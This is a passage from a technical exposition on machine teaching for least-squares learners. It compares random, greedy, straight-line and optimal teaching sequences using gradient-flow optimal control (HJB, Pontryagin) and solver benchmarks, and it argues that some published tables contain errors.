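random examples, where L is the largest curvature of any single example's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of the average loss. If σ² is zero, the second term in the brackets vanishes and ε appears only in the logarithm. Otherwise the number of examples grows as 1/ε², apart from the logarithm.

Suppose a learner has 20 parameters and starts at distance 1 from the target. The inputs are random, with length 1 and spread evenly over all directions, and the labels are correct except for random noise with standard deviation 0.1. Then L = 1, μ = 1/20 and σ² = 0.01. At a fixed step size of 0.01, the learner approaches the target until it is about 0.03 away, then hovers there because the noise adds as much error as the learning removes. Getting within 0.01 requires a smaller step size and, by the formula, about 793,000 examples, compared with 397 without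 noise.

The larger figure is a guarantee, and a more efficient use of the data would need fewer examples. But even an ordinary least-squares fit to all the examples at once would need about 40,000, and 100 times as many for each further factor of 10 in accuracy. At η = 0.01, a teacher who presents truthfully labeled inputs aimed along the gap needs 459 examples to shrink the gap to 1% of its initial size, and another 229 for each further factor of 10. This is the exponential gain that Liu and colleagues had in mind. It arises mostly because the teacher knows the target and can label without noise, while a random stream reveals the target only through noisy labels.

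A teacher with a fixed pool of noisy examples can even benefit from the noise. If the noise-free label for an input is above the learner's prediction and noise has pushed the recorded label higher still, the example moves the learner further in the right direction than a noise-free one would, and it gets a better greedy score. Liu and colleagues drew labels with noise in their 2017 ridge regression experiment, so the greedy teacher had exaggerated labels to choose from.

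With logistic loss and labels of 1 and −1, random data is always noisy in this sense. The gradient on an example is never zero at any finite target, so σ² is positive even if every label agrees with the target's own classification. With hinge loss, the gradients are zero once the learner scores every example at least 1 on the correct side, so it stops, possibly far from w*. The gain from choosing examples, measured by distance to a particular target, can therefore be much larger for these classifiers than for least squares, where the random learner eventually reaches the target.

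### What each freedom is worth

A teacher of a least-squares learner can gain on a random teacher by choosing the inputs and by choosing the labels. The table compares these two advantages for 20 parameters, η = 0.01, noise-free examples and inputs of length 1. Random inputs are spread evenly over all directions, and the goal is to cut the distance to the target to 1% of its starting value. The counts are calculated from the update rule, not taken from a published experiment.

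| Inputs | Labels | Squared distance after one example, as a share of the previous value | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Truthful | 1 − η(2 − η)/d = 0.999005 on average | about 9,250 |
| Random | Free | 1 − 1/d = 0.95 on average | about 180 |
| Chosen | Truthful | (1 − η)² = 0.9801 | 459 |
| Chosen | Free | 0 | 1 |

In the first row, the share follows from the formula for one truthful step above. The squared cosines between an input and 20 perpendicular directions add up to 1, and with inputs spread evenly each has the same average, so cos²θ averages 1/20. Cutting the distance to 1% means cutting its square to one ten-thousandth, and

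log(10,000) / −log(0.999005) ≈ 9,250.

In the second row, the teacher uses the greedy label from the previous section, which makes the update an orthogonal projection:

w' − w* = e − (e·x)x/‖x‖².

This is exactly a Kaczmarz step. The step size drops out because the teacher exaggerates the label enough to compensate for it. Each example now removes a fraction cos²θ of the squared distance, which averages 1/20, instead of about a fiftieth of that. The average squared distance falls by a factor of 10,000 after log(10,000)/−log(0.95) ≈ 180 examples. Unlucky runs raise this average, so a typical run reaches the same reduction after about 171.

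When the teacher chooses the inputs but must label them truthfully, the distance itself falls by 1% per example, so it takes 459 examples to fall below 1% of its starting value (0.99^459 is the first power of 0.99 below 0.01). When the teacher chooses both inputs and labels, the one-step solution from the first section applies.

When the labels are truthful, choosing the inputs reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of about 20, the dimension. When the inputs are random, choosing the labels reduces it by a factor of about 50, roughly 1/(2η), so choosing the labels helps more at this step size. Choosing the inputs helps more when η is above about 0.025, because the number of examples needed with chosen inputs falls as η grows, while the number needed with chosen labels stays at 180.

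The dimension affects only the random rows. With 1,000 parameters instead of 20, the four counts would be about 463,000, about 9,200, 459 and 1.

Freely chosen labels can be extreme. If the starting distance is 1, a random input typically has an inner product of about 0.22 with the gap, so the first label in the second row must differ from the learner's prediction by about 22. In the last row the difference is 100. A limit on labels would rule out both, at least at the start. The rows with truthful labels are therefore a better guide to what a constrained teacher can achieve.

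### Choosing from a pool

The theorem assumes that the teacher can make an input that points along the gap. With a pool of existing inputs, it can only choose one that points roughly the right way. Liu and colleagues measure how well a pool covers the possible directions by its pool volume, which they define as the minimum over w of the maximum over x in the pool of (w·x)/‖w‖². Doubling w halves this ratio, so the pool volume is zero for any finite pool, although they say it lies between 0 and 1.

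The measure that their argument calls for is a worst-case cosine,

c = min over e of max over x of |e·x| / (‖e‖‖x‖),

where e ranges over all the gaps in the span of the pool. It is the cosine of the angle between the gap and the best available input, for the gap that the pool serves worst. The absolute value is there because a teacher with a rescalable pool can also flip an input.

With c in place of the pool volume, their theorem for rescalable pools makes sense. If the teacher scales the input to length γ‖e‖, and its cosine with the gap is c, the update gives

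‖e'‖² = ‖e‖²(1 − 2ηγβc + (ηγβ)²).

The distance shrinks as long as 0 < γβ < 2c/η, which is the condition in their theorem. The best value, γβ = c/η, multiplies the squared distance by 1 − c². The teacher can therefore finish in one step when c is 1, but makes almost no progress from the worst gaps when c is close to zero.

Nutini, Sepehry and colleagues (2016) independently arrived at the same constant in *Convergence Rates for Greedy Kaczmarz Algorithms, and Faster Randomized Kaczmarz Rules*. They analyzed a rule for Kaczmarz's method that always picks the equation whose solutions lie farthest from the current guess. When inputs have length 1, this rule is the greedy teacher with truthful labels. They proved that each step multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most 1 − c². This guarantee is never worse than the corresponding one for uniformly random equations, and for a system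 of m equations it can be up to m times better. The rule uses only the labels and the current guess, so in this special case a greedy teacher that has the labels gains nothing from also knowing w*.

The simplest pool shows both the limits of the bound and the size of the gain. Let the pool consist of the 100 coordinate vectors in 100 dimensions, each with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and let η = 1 with truthful labels. Presenting one of them sets that coordinate of the learner to its target value and leaves the others alone. If the learner starts with an error in every coordinate, the greedy teacher never has to repeat an example and finishes in exactly 100 steps. A random teacher keeps drawing coordinates that are already correct. The expected number of draws until every coordinate has come up at least once is

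100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100) ≈ 519.

This is the coupon collector's problem, in which a person buys packets at random until they have a full set of coupons. The greedy teacher is about five times as fast as random sampling here, and its advantage grows only with the logarithm of the pool's size.

The worst-case cosine of this pool is 0.1, for a gap with equal errors in every coordinate, so the bound on the squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.99 per step. Nutini and colleagues point out that the bounds for greedy and random selection are identical in this case. Under either bound, cutting the distance to 1% could take 917 steps. The bound is pessimistic for the greedy teacher because it assumes the worst-case gap at every step, whereas each correction raises the best cosine between the remaining gap and an example in the pool.

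The advantage also depends on the step size and on where the error lies. With the same pool but η = 0.01, each example corrects only 1% of one coordinate's error. If the errors are equal in all 100 coordinates, the greedy teacher needs about 458 passes through the pool, or about 45,800 steps. A random teacher needs about 46,300 steps to reach the same average squared distance, so choosing examples gives almost no advantage. If the whole error is in one coordinate, the greedy teacher needs 459 steps and the random teacher still needs about 46,300. These two starting points are the extremes of Nutini and colleagues' comparison.

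In a few dimensions, a modest pool is nearly as good as synthesis. If ten inputs in the plane are spaced 18 degrees apart over a half-turn, the best one is at most 9 degrees from any gap or its opposite, so c² is at least about 0.98. No realistic pool covers all directions this well in high dimensions. In 1,000 dimensions, a pool would need more than 10⁶⁰ inputs to keep c above 0.5. A pool of 2,000 random unit-length inputs in that many dimensions still helps at the start. Its best input typically removes about 13 times as much squared distance as an average one, whereas a synthesized input would remove 1,000 times as much.

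Nutini and colleagues also compared the rules in noise-free simulations with up to 2,500 equations. Each equation involved only a few of the unknowns, so finding the greedy choice took little computation. The greedy rules beat all the others on a lattice-shaped system and on a problem of spreading known labels to similar data points. On a third system, in which about one equation in 11 was 10,000 times longer than the rest, the rule that accounts for length got closest to the solution. Cycling through the equations in a fixed order also beat random selection in most experiments, but it was clearly slower than the greedy rules.

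## Conditions that a shortest teaching sequence must meet

A teacher can use far fewer examples than random selection would and still use far more than necessary. Comparing teachers can't show that a sequence is the shortest, because an untried one may be shorter. Lessard and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every shortest sequence must meet. They work with gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, where the standard theorems of optimal control apply.

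### From steps to a flow

One update changes the least-squares learner by η(y − w·x)x. Suppose that each example takes η units of time. As η shrinks, the separate steps merge into a smooth path with velocity

dw/dt = (y − w·x)x.

The step size η no longer appears. A path that takes time t_f corresponds to about t_f/η examples. For the move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) with both limits equal to 1, the fastest path takes 1.52 units of time. This corresponds to 152 examples at η = 0.01, close to the 151 in the computed sequence.

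The learner's top speed depends on its direction. Let r be the length of w, and suppose the teacher wants to move the learner at an angle θ to w. If the teacher presents an input of length ρ in that direction with label R_y, the learner moves at speed ρ(R_y − ρr cos θ). When the direction leads inward, cos θ is negative and a longer input always moves the learner faster. When it leads outward, a longer input also raises the learner's prediction toward the label, which shrinks the error, so lengthening the input beyond R_y/(2r cos θ) slows the learner down. With unit limits, a learner at (1, 0) can move toward the origin at speed 2 but away from it at a speed of only 1/4.

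Some minimum-time problems have no fastest solution. Liberzon's (2011) optimal control textbook gives the example of a point that must travel a distance of 1 at any speed below 1. The trip can take any time above 1 but not 1 itself, so no trip is the fastest. Filippov's theorem, which Liberzon also covers, rules out such cases if the velocities available at each state form a closed, bounded and convex set and no path reaches infinity in finite time. (In a convex set, the average of any two members is also a member.) The least-squares learner meets both requirements because the speeds above trace out a convex region at every w and grow at most linearly with r. The teacher can also reach any target, passing through the origin if necessary, so a fastest path always exists.

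### An equation for every starting point

Let V(w) be the shortest time in which the teacher can bring the learner from w to the target. During a short time Δ, the learner moves to w + Δ(y − w·x)x. The teacher's best total is Δ plus the shortest time from there, so

V(w) = min [Δ + V(w + Δ(y − w·x)x)],

where the minimum is over all admissible examples. Expanding V for small Δ and cancelling V(w) from both sides gives the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equation for this problem:

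min (y − w·x)(∇V(w)·x) = −1, with V(w*) = 0.

The gradient ∇V(w) points in the direction in which the remaining time V(w) grows fastest. The best example reduces the remaining time by one unit per unit of time, and no example reduces it faster.

A solution V of this equation gives a feedback policy in which the teacher, at any model w, presents an example that attains the minimum. If V is smooth, it also proves that the policy is optimal. Along any admissible path, V falls at a rate of at most 1, and it must fall from V(w_0) to zero by the time the learner reaches the target, so no path can take less time than V(w_0).

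V is hard to compute because it has to be found for every w at once. The discrete version of the calculation works backward from the target, and Liberzon compares the number of operations it needs with the number needed to try every sequence forward. With M possible inputs, N possible states and T steps, the forward search takes on the order of M^T × T operations and the backward method N × M × T. For 2,000 examples, ten steps and 10,000 states, the backward method needs about 2 × 10⁸ operations and the forward search about 10³⁴. But a grid with 100 values per parameter has 10,000 states when the model has two parameters and 10⁴⁰ when it has 20.

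V may also have kinks, where its gradient does not exist. Liberzon describes such kinks as typical of problems with bounded controls and a terminal cost, and an example below shows that they occur in teaching too. The theory of viscosity solutions, which Crandall and Lions introduced in the early 1980s, gives the HJB equation a precise meaning at these points.

### Conditions along a single path

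While Bellman was developing this approach in the United States, Lev Pontryagin and his school in the Soviet Union found conditions that involve only one path. The Pontryagin Maximum Principle attaches to the path a second vector p, the co-state, which changes as the learner moves. For the least-squares learner, every fastest path has a co-state that meets these conditions:

1. The learner follows dw/dt = (y − w·x)x from w_0 to w*.
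2. The co-state follows dp/dt = (p·x)x.
3. At each moment, the example (x, y) makes (y − w·x)(p·x) as small as any admissible example can.
4. That smallest value is always −1.

Where V is smooth, p is its gradient at the learner's current model, and the conditions follow from the HJB equation. Conditions 3 and 4 are that equation evaluated along the path. Condition 2 comes from holding fixed the example that is best at w. The quantity (y − w·x)(∇V(w)·x) + 1 is then zero at w and nonnegative at nearby models, so its gradient with respect to w is zero at w. That gradient is the sum of dp/dt, from the change in ∇V, and −(p·x)x, from the change in the error. Setting the sum to zero gives the co-state equation.

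This shortcut fails where V has kinks. Pontryagin's conditions still hold there, but the general proof is much longer and doesn't use V. Liberzon states the principle with the opposite signs, so in his version the teacher maximizes, which is why the principle is called the maximum principle.

The co-state p gives the change in remaining time per small change in the model. Liberzon notes that economists would call it a shadow price. For example, when a learner with unit limits is at norm 1 and moving outward toward a more distant target in the same direction, p has length 4 and points toward the origin. Starting 0.01 farther out would save 0.04 units of time, or about four examples at η = 0.01.

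The general principle also allows a degenerate case, in which the 1 that stands for elapsed time drops out and the smallest value in condition 4 is zero. Lessard and colleagues omit this case from their statement, and it can't occur for the least-squares learner. The principle requires p to be nonzero in the degenerate case, and a short input pointing against p, with label R_y, then makes (y − w·x)(p·x) negative, so the smallest value can't be zero.

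Pontryagin's conditions take much less work to solve than the HJB equation but give much less information. They are ordinary differential equations along one path, so the teacher can ignore models the learner will never visit. However, their solution is an open-loop plan for one starting point. They are also only necessary conditions, so a path that meets them may not be the fastest.

### The label can stay at its limit

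The expression (y − w·x)(p·x) is linear in y, so it is smallest at y = R_y or y = −R_y. Reversing the signs of both x and y changes neither the learner's movement nor the co-state's. The teacher can therefore always use the label R_y and choose only the inputs.

The same is true of individual steps at any step size, as Lessard and colleagues show in an appendix. Given any admissible example (x, y), they look for a number a between −1 and 1 such that the input ax with label R_y produces the same update. Writing m for the prediction w·x, this requires

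ma² − R_y a + (y − m) = 0.

The left side equals R_y + y at a = −1, which is never negative, and y − R_y at a = 1, which is never positive, so it must equal zero for some a in [−1, 1].

For example, suppose a learner at (0, 1) receives the input (0.6, 0.8) with label 0, under unit limits. The prediction is 0.8, and the equation gives a ≈ −0.554. The input (−0.333, −0.443) with label 1 therefore moves the learner in the same way.

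A teacher that can shorten and flip inputs in this way can use one fixed label instead of a range of labels. The fixed label usually differs from the one the target model would give. For example, if the target is (1, 0) and inputs have length at most 1, the target model gives the label 1 only to the input (1, 0).

What remains at each moment is a small quadratic problem in x:

min over ‖x‖ ≤ R_x of (R_y − w·x)(p·x) = −1.

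Solving it gives the next input, and the requirement that the minimum equal −1 fixes the length of p once its direction is known.

### Five regimes

The solution depends on how w and p lie relative to each other. The table lists the five regimes that Lessard and colleagues distinguish, with their numbering. The constants are rederived from the quadratic problem, with r for the length of w.

| Regime | Position of w and p | Optimal input | Next regime |
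|---|---|---|---|
| I, origin | w = 0, and p has length 1/(R_x R_y) | Length R_x, pointing against p | III |
| II, positive alignment | w = αp, with α = R_x r(R_y + R_x r) | Length R_x, pointing against w | I |
| III, negative alignment inside the ball | w = −αp and r ≤ R_y/(2R_x), with α = R_x r(R_y − R_x r) | Length R_x, pointing along w | IV |
| IV, negative alignment outside the ball | w = −αp and r > R_y/(2R_x), with α = R_y²/4 | Any admissible x with w·x = R_y/2 | None |
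| V, general position | w and p not parallel | Length R_x, in the plane of w and p, at an angle found numerically | None |

A path can also start in any regime, or end before it moves to the next one.

At the origin, the prediction is zero for every input, so the teacher minimizes R_y(p·x) by using the longest input that points against p. In the second, third and fourth regimes, the problem reduces to choosing the prediction m = w·x, which can lie anywhere between −R_x r and R_x r. With positive alignment, the teacher minimizes (R_y − m)m/α, which is smallest at m = −R_x r, so the learner moves straight toward the origin as fast as possible. With negative alignment, the teacher instead maximizes (R_y − m)m, which peaks at m = R_y/2. Inside the ball of radius R_y/(2R_x), the prediction can't reach R_y/2, so the teacher uses the longest input, pointed outward. Outside the ball, any input that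 produces a prediction of R_y/2 is equally good.

Lessard and colleagues give the constant for the third regime as α = Rr(1 − Rr), where R is the radius of the ball, but this appears to be a misprint. With unit limits, it equals 0.1875 at the ball's edge, where the fourth regime requires 0.25. The constant in the table gives 0.25 on both sides of the edge. The paper also says that w and p move in the same direction at the origin and in the second regime, but they move in opposite directions. Neither correction changes the sequence of regimes.

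An aligned path that starts with positive alignment goes straight to the origin and out the other side. With unit limits, it takes ln(1 + r) units of time to reach the origin from distance r, and another ln 2 (about 0.69) to reach the edge of the ball.

Beyond the edge, the path has a freedom that no other regime has. The velocity is (R_y/2)x, and only the part of x along w is fixed, so the teacher can steer sideways at no cost in time. At (1, 0) with unit limits, for instance, the input must have the form (0.5, u), where u can be anything between about −0.87 and 0.87. Whatever u is, the squared norm of w grows at the rate R_y²/2. In this regime the remaining time therefore has an exact formula,

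V(w) = 2(‖w*‖² − ‖w‖²)/R_y²,

as long as the target isn't too far to the side. Steering as hard as possible, the learner can turn by at most about 39 degrees between norm 0.5 and norm 1, and by about 107 degrees between norm 1 and norm 2.

Along any path in the plane that meets Pontryagin's conditions, w and p are either always parallel or never parallel (general position). This is because w₁p₂ − w₂p₁, which is zero exactly when w and p are parallel, stays constant along the path. Its rate of change equals, up to sign, the derivative of (R_y − w·x)(p·x) as x rotates, and that derivative is zero when x is the best input.

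The move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) stays entirely in general position. Solving the conditions numerically for unit limits gives a first input of about (0.95, −0.32). The greedy teacher's first input, (0.52, −0.85), brings the learner closer to the target right away but also shortens w more. The fastest path stays at least about 0.89 from the origin. Its last input is about (0.22, −0.97), again with the label 1, although the target model would label it 0.22.

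### Two dimensions are enough

A general-position path stays in the plane of w and p. The best input x lies in this plane because any component outside it would use up length without changing w·x or p·x. Since w and p both move along x, they stay in the plane too. Aligned paths follow a straight line until they reach the edge of the ball.

Only in the fourth regime can a path leave the plane, because there the teacher can steer sideways in any direction. Lessard and colleagues show that the teacher never has to leave it. If the learner can reach the target in this regime, the teacher can turn it as sharply as possible until it points in the target's direction, then move it straight outward. This path stays in a plane and takes the same time as any other path to the target in this regime, because the norm grows at the same rate however the teacher steers.

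At least one fastest path therefore lies in a two-dimensional plane through the origin, however many parameters the learner has. If w_0 and w* do not lie on the same line through the origin, that plane is the one containing both.

This makes a search in high dimensions much smaller. For a learner with 1,000 parameters, a sequence of 151 examples involves 151 inputs and 151 models, or 302,000 numbers. In the plane, it takes only 604. The HJB equation also becomes easier to solve on a grid. By symmetry, V(w) can depend only on how far w extends along w* and the length of its component perpendicular to w*, so a grid over two variables covers every model. The minimum teaching time is the same in any space of two or more dimensions, provided the limits, the norms and the angle between start and target stay the same.

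The theorem assumes that the teacher can use any input up to length R_x in any direction. If the inputs come from a fixed pool, or each coordinate is limited separately, the best path may have to leave the plane of w_0 and w*. The proof also assumes gradient flow. For finite step sizes, Lessard and colleagues still restrict their computations to this plane, which is a good approximation for small η but not exact, as the last example below shows.

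### Several paths can meet the conditions

In the plane, the initial co-state in Pontryagin's conditions has two components. Its direction determines its length, because the minimum in the quadratic problem must be −1, so only one angle is unknown. The shooting method guesses this angle, follows the equations forward from w_0, checks how close the path comes to w*, and adjusts the guess.

For a start at (−2, 1), a target at (1, 0) and unit limits, Lessard and colleagues found two angles that lead to the target. The faster path goes around the origin through about 153 degrees and takes 2.58 units of time. The slower one goes around the other way, through about 207 degrees, and takes 3.26 units, so at η = 0.01 it would need about 68 more examples. Each path is faster than the paths close to it, so a local condition cannot rule out the slower one.

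The aligned regimes supply a third candidate. The learner goes straight to the origin, comes out on the opposite side and curves toward the target once it has left the ball, which it can do because the required turn of about 27 degrees is within the 39-degree limit. This takes

ln(1 + √5) + ln 2 + 2(1 − 0.25) ≈ 3.37

units of time. The shooting method can miss such paths, because in the fourth regime p does not determine the next input.

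Slower candidates are easy to discard, but only once we know that no candidate is missing, which is harder to establish. A solver that stops at the first path meeting the conditions may return one that is not the fastest. The HJB equation could show which path is fastest, but it would have to be solved over the whole plane.

The straight path from (−1, 0) through the origin to the target at (1, 0) meets all of Pontryagin's conditions, but it takes about 2.89 units of time, while curving around the origin takes about 2.67. By symmetry, the learner can curve above or below the origin in the same time, so a feedback policy has to choose between the two paths arbitrarily at (−1, 0). V has a kink there because moving the starting point either up or down shortens the trip.

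### A lower bound from the growth of the norm

The norm argument in the fourth regime also works for individual steps, and it gives a lower bound on teaching time that requires no solver. The bound is not in Lessard and colleagues' paper, but it follows from the update rule in a few lines. Let e = y − w·x be the amount by which the label exceeds the prediction, so that w' = w + ηex. Multiplying out the square gives

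‖w'‖² − ‖w‖² = 2ηe(w·x) + η²e²‖x‖².

Since w·x = y − e, the right side equals

2ηye − η(2 − η‖x‖²)e².

If η‖x‖² is below 2, this is largest when e = y/(2 − η‖x‖²), where its value is ηy²/(2 − η‖x‖²). One admissible example can therefore raise the squared norm by at most

ηR_y²/(2 − ηR_x²), provided that ηR_x² is below 2.

Adding up T steps gives

T ≥ (‖w*‖² − ‖w_0‖²)(2 − ηR_x²)/(ηR_y²).

Moving the weights from norm 1 to norm 2 raises their squared norm by 3. With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and with input norms and label magnitudes limited to 1, each example adds at most 0.01/1.99 to the squared norm, so the teacher needs at least 3 × 1.99/0.01 = 597 examples. This bound holds for any sequence, greedy or optimal, and for any number of parameters.

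This lower bound is also nearly exact. If the teacher always chooses inputs for which the learner predicts 0.5, each example adds at least 0.005 to the squared norm, so 600 examples are enough. Those examples can rotate the learner's weight vector by up to about 107 degrees, more than the 90 degrees needed to go from (0, 1) to (2, 0). The minimum teaching time is therefore between 597 and 600 examples, although Lessard and colleagues list a sequence of 148 for the same move.

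Doubling the label limit R_y cuts the bound to a quarter, but doubling the input limit R_x barely changes it when η is small. Once the learner's prediction can reach half the label limit, longer inputs do not make its weight norm grow faster. The bound is zero or negative, and so gives no information, when the target is no farther from the origin than the start, as in the move from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

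The two-dimensional theorem stops being exact in the 597-example case. To finish in exactly 597 examples, every step must achieve the largest possible increase in norm, which requires an input of full length and a prediction of about 0.4975. Each such input turns the learner by a small angle that depends only on the learner's current norm. In a plane, the teacher can only choose whether each turn goes left or right, so 597 examples can reach only finitely many directions. With a third dimension, the turns can also tilt out of the plane, and the same number of examples can reach a continuous range of directions. For almost every target of norm 2 within that range, a teacher who stays in the plane needs at least one more example.

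## Computing a shortest sequence and checking it

No formula gives the shortest sequence for the least-squares learner, so the teacher has to compute one. Lessard and colleagues use two programs. NLP, for nonlinear programming, searches for the list of examples at a given step size, and CNLP searches for the fastest path under gradient flow. CNLP takes a few seconds at any step size but returns a curve instead of a list of examples. NLP returns the list but slows down sharply as the list gets longer, so the two programs work best together.

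### The procedure

1. Rewrite the start and the target as points in the plane that contains them and the origin.
2. Find the shortest time t_f under gradient flow.
3. Estimate the number of examples as t_f/η.
4. If the estimate is moderate, look for an actual sequence of T examples, and search for the smallest T that works.
5. Run the sequence on the learner and measure how far from the target it ends.

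To rewrite the problem in the plane, the teacher points the first axis along w* and the second along the part of w_0 perpendicular to w*. Suppose the target is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the start is (0, 0, 1). These vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, so the problem becomes moving from (0, 1) to (1, 0). An input of (0.95, −0.32) in the plane is 0.95 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) − 0.32 × (0, 0, 1) = (0.57, 0.76, −0.32) in the original coordinates. The same arithmetic works for a learner with 1,000 parameters.

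For the continuous problem, CNLP places 100 points along the unknown path. The unknowns are the model and the input at each point, and the total time t_f. Between neighboring points, the change in the model must equal the elapsed time multiplied by the average of the velocities at the two points. A general-purpose solver, IPOPT, searches for the smallest t_f that satisfies these constraints. Unlike the shooting method, CNLP needs no co-state and no guess at its starting direction.

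For the discrete problem, NLP fixes T and checks whether a sequence of that length exists. Its unknowns are the T inputs and the models between them. Each model must follow from the previous one by the update rule with the label R_y, no input may have a norm greater than R_x, and the last model must equal w*. There is nothing to minimize, so the solver only has to satisfy these constraints. A binary search over T then finds the smallest value for which the solver succeeds. Binary search is valid because an input of zero leaves the model unchanged, so a teacher who can finish in T examples can also finish in T + 1.

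The search needs a lower and an upper limit. The norm-growth bound from the previous section supplies a lower one when the target is farther from the origin than the start. A simple heuristic that Lessard and colleagues call STRAIGHT supplies an upper one. It always moves the learner directly toward the target, as far as the limits allow. Let u be the unit vector toward the target and m = w·u. With unit limits, STRAIGHT presents u itself while m is at most 1/2, and beyond that it shortens the input to u/(2m), which keeps the learner's prediction at 1/2. If m rises from m_0 (at most 1/2) to m_1 on the way, the trip under gradient flow takes

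- ln((1 − m_0)/(1 − m_1)) if m_1 is at most 1/2,
- ln(2(1 − m_0)) + 2m_1² − 1/2 if m_1 is larger.

From (0, 1) to (1, 0), m rises from −0.707 to 0.707, which takes 1.73 units of time, or about 173 examples at η = 0.01. Lessard and colleagues counted 172.

### Four methods on three tasks

Lessard and colleagues compared NLP and CNLP with STRAIGHT and GREEDY, their name for the greedy teacher. All three tasks end at (1, 0), with unit limits and η = 0.01.

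| Start | t_f from CNLP | t_f/η | NLP | STRAIGHT | GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 1.52 | 152 | 151 | 172 | 219 |
| (0, 2.5) | 1.53 | 153 | 153 | 166 | 241 |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 2.59 | 259 | 259 | 305 | 310 |

The estimate t_f/η is within one example of the NLP count on every task. GREEDY needs 20% to 58% more examples than NLP. STRAIGHT needs only 8% to 18% more and takes one line of arithmetic per step, so a teacher who can accept a slightly longer sequence has little need for a solver on tasks like these.

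The first two tasks take almost the same time, although the second starts 2.5 times as far from the origin. Steps toward the origin are longer when the parameters are larger, so the learner covers the extra distance quickly.

Lessard and colleagues also timed the two programs on a laptop, at three step sizes.

| Start | NLP, η = 0.4 | NLP, η = 0.02 | NLP, η = 0.001 | CNLP, any η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
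| (0, 1) | 3 examples, 0.013 s | 75 examples, 0.14 s | 1,499 examples, 59.37 s | 4.1 s |
| (0, 2.5) | 5 examples, 0.008 s | 76 examples, 0.11 s | 1,519 examples, 53.28 s | 2.37 s |
| (−1.5, 0.5) | 6 examples, 0.012 s | 128 examples, 0.63 s | 2,570 examples, 310.08 s | 2.11 s |

NLP is faster than CNLP for sequences of up to 128 examples and far slower for sequences of 1,500 or more. As η falls from 0.02 to 0.001, the sequences get about 20 times longer and the running time grows 400 to 500 times, roughly as the square of the length. If that trend continued to η = 0.0001, the step size Liu and colleagues used on artificial data, the first task would need about 15,000 examples and well over an hour of computing, assuming the solver converged. Lessard and colleagues warn that IPOPT and the commercial solver Knitro can handle only moderate values of T.

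### Why GREEDY stalls

A model's one-step reachable set contains every model the learner could have after one more admissible example. For a learner at (1, 0) with unit limits and η = 0.1, this set extends 0.2 toward the origin and 0.1 to either side, but only 0.025 away from the origin. Lessard and colleagues use the term "compressed" for the direction toward the nearest edge, here away from the origin, because the learner makes the least progress along it.

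GREEDY takes no account of where these short steps lie. On the move from (0, 1) to (1, 0) at η = 0.1, its first examples lean toward the origin, where steps are long, and each one removes a large part of the distance to the target. Following the greedy rule example by example shows what this costs:

- After 6 examples, the learner is near (0.46, 0.28), and its norm has fallen from 1 to 0.54.
- After 11 examples, it is near (0.70, 0), on the line from the origin to the target. The distance to the target has dropped from 1.41 to 0.30.
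- The last 0.30 lies in the compressed direction and takes 10 more examples.

The total of 21 matches the count that Lessard and colleagues report for GREEDY, while their NLP sequence has 14 examples. GREEDY's early steps make its sequence longer. By the norm-growth bound, one example at this step size can add at most 0.053 to the squared norm. After six greedy examples, the squared norm is 0.29 and has to reach 1, so even a perfect teacher taking over then would need at least 14 more examples, or 20 in all. The optimal path avoids this delay by staying at least about 0.89 from the origin, as the previous section described.

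STRAIGHT often does better than GREEDY because the learner's weights usually lose less norm along the way. For example, the straight line from (0, 1) to (1, 0) stays at least 0.71 from the origin. On the third task, Lessard and colleagues found that both heuristics eventually shorten their inputs as the learner nears the target, while NLP and CNLP use full-length inputs throughout. Inputs that shrink toward the end of a computed sequence therefore suggest that a shorter sequence exists.

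### A table that appears to have start and target reversed

Lessard and colleagues ran increasingly large tasks to show how far the heuristics can fall behind. As printed, the learner starts at (0, a) and the target is (2a, 0), for a = 1, 2, 4 and 8, with η = 0.01. NLP takes 148 to 346 examples and GREEDY takes 233 to 10,581. By the norm-growth bound, moving from norm a to norm 2a takes at least 597a² examples. All twelve printed counts are below that bound, including those for GREEDY.

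If the learner instead starts at (2a, 0) and the target is (0, a), the counts make sense. The move is now inward, so the norm-growth bound no longer rules anything out, and two independent calculations come close to the printed numbers. The formula for STRAIGHT given above reproduces its column to within three examples. For NLP, a simple strategy gives an upper estimate. The teacher always presents an input of length 1 at an angle of 114 degrees to the learner's current parameters. The learner then follows a logarithmic spiral, which turns it through 90 degrees while its norm halves. Under gradient flow, with q = 0.404 the size of the cosine of that angle, this takes

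(1/q²) ln((1 + 2aq)/(1 + aq))

units of time. The optimal sequence should be slightly shorter than the spiral, and the printed NLP counts are.

| a | Least possible, as printed | NLP | Spiral, reversed | STRAIGHT | STRAIGHT formula, reversed | GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 597 | 148 | 155 | 161 | 162 | 233 |
| 2 | 2,388 | 221 | 227 | 330 | 331 | 721 |
| 4 | 9,552 | 292 | 295 | 867 | 869 | 2,667 |
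| 8 | 38,208 | 346 | 348 | 2,849 | 2,852 | 10,581 |

Judging from the numbers, the columns of starts and targets were most likely swapped. The table is the same in the preprint and the conference proceedings, and the text in both versions also describes a move from norm a to norm 2a.

The comparison between methods still holds after the correction, but the claim by Lessard and colleagues that the ratio between each heuristic and NLP grows exponentially does not. GREEDY takes 1.6, 3.3, 9.1 and 30.6 times as many examples as NLP, so each doubling of a multiplies the ratio by between 2.1 and 3.3. For STRAIGHT, the multipliers range from 1.4 to 2.8. Exponential growth would require the multiplier to square with each doubling, whereas a roughly constant multiplier means the ratio grows as a power of a.

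The ratio between STRAIGHT and NLP eventually grows as a², quadrupling with each doubling of a. The spiral's time approaches 4.25 units as a grows, so at η = 0.01 no more than about 425 examples are necessary, however large a is. The straight line from (2a, 0) to (0, a) passes within 0.894a of the origin, and the learner then has to regain a²/5 in squared norm at a rate of at most 1/2 per unit of time. That takes at least 0.4a² units of time, or 40a² examples. GREEDY behaves the same way, with its count rising by a factor of 3.97 in the last doubling.

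### Sequences that are too short or too long

NLP should in principle return the exact minimum, but Lessard and colleagues report two different sets of NLP counts for the same tasks, one in the timing table above and one in the legends of their plots. At η = 0.001, the table has 1,499, 1,519 and 2,570 examples and the plots have 1,515, 1,531 and 2,594. The counts predicted from CNLP's times are about 1,520, 1,530 and 2,590, closer to those in the plots.

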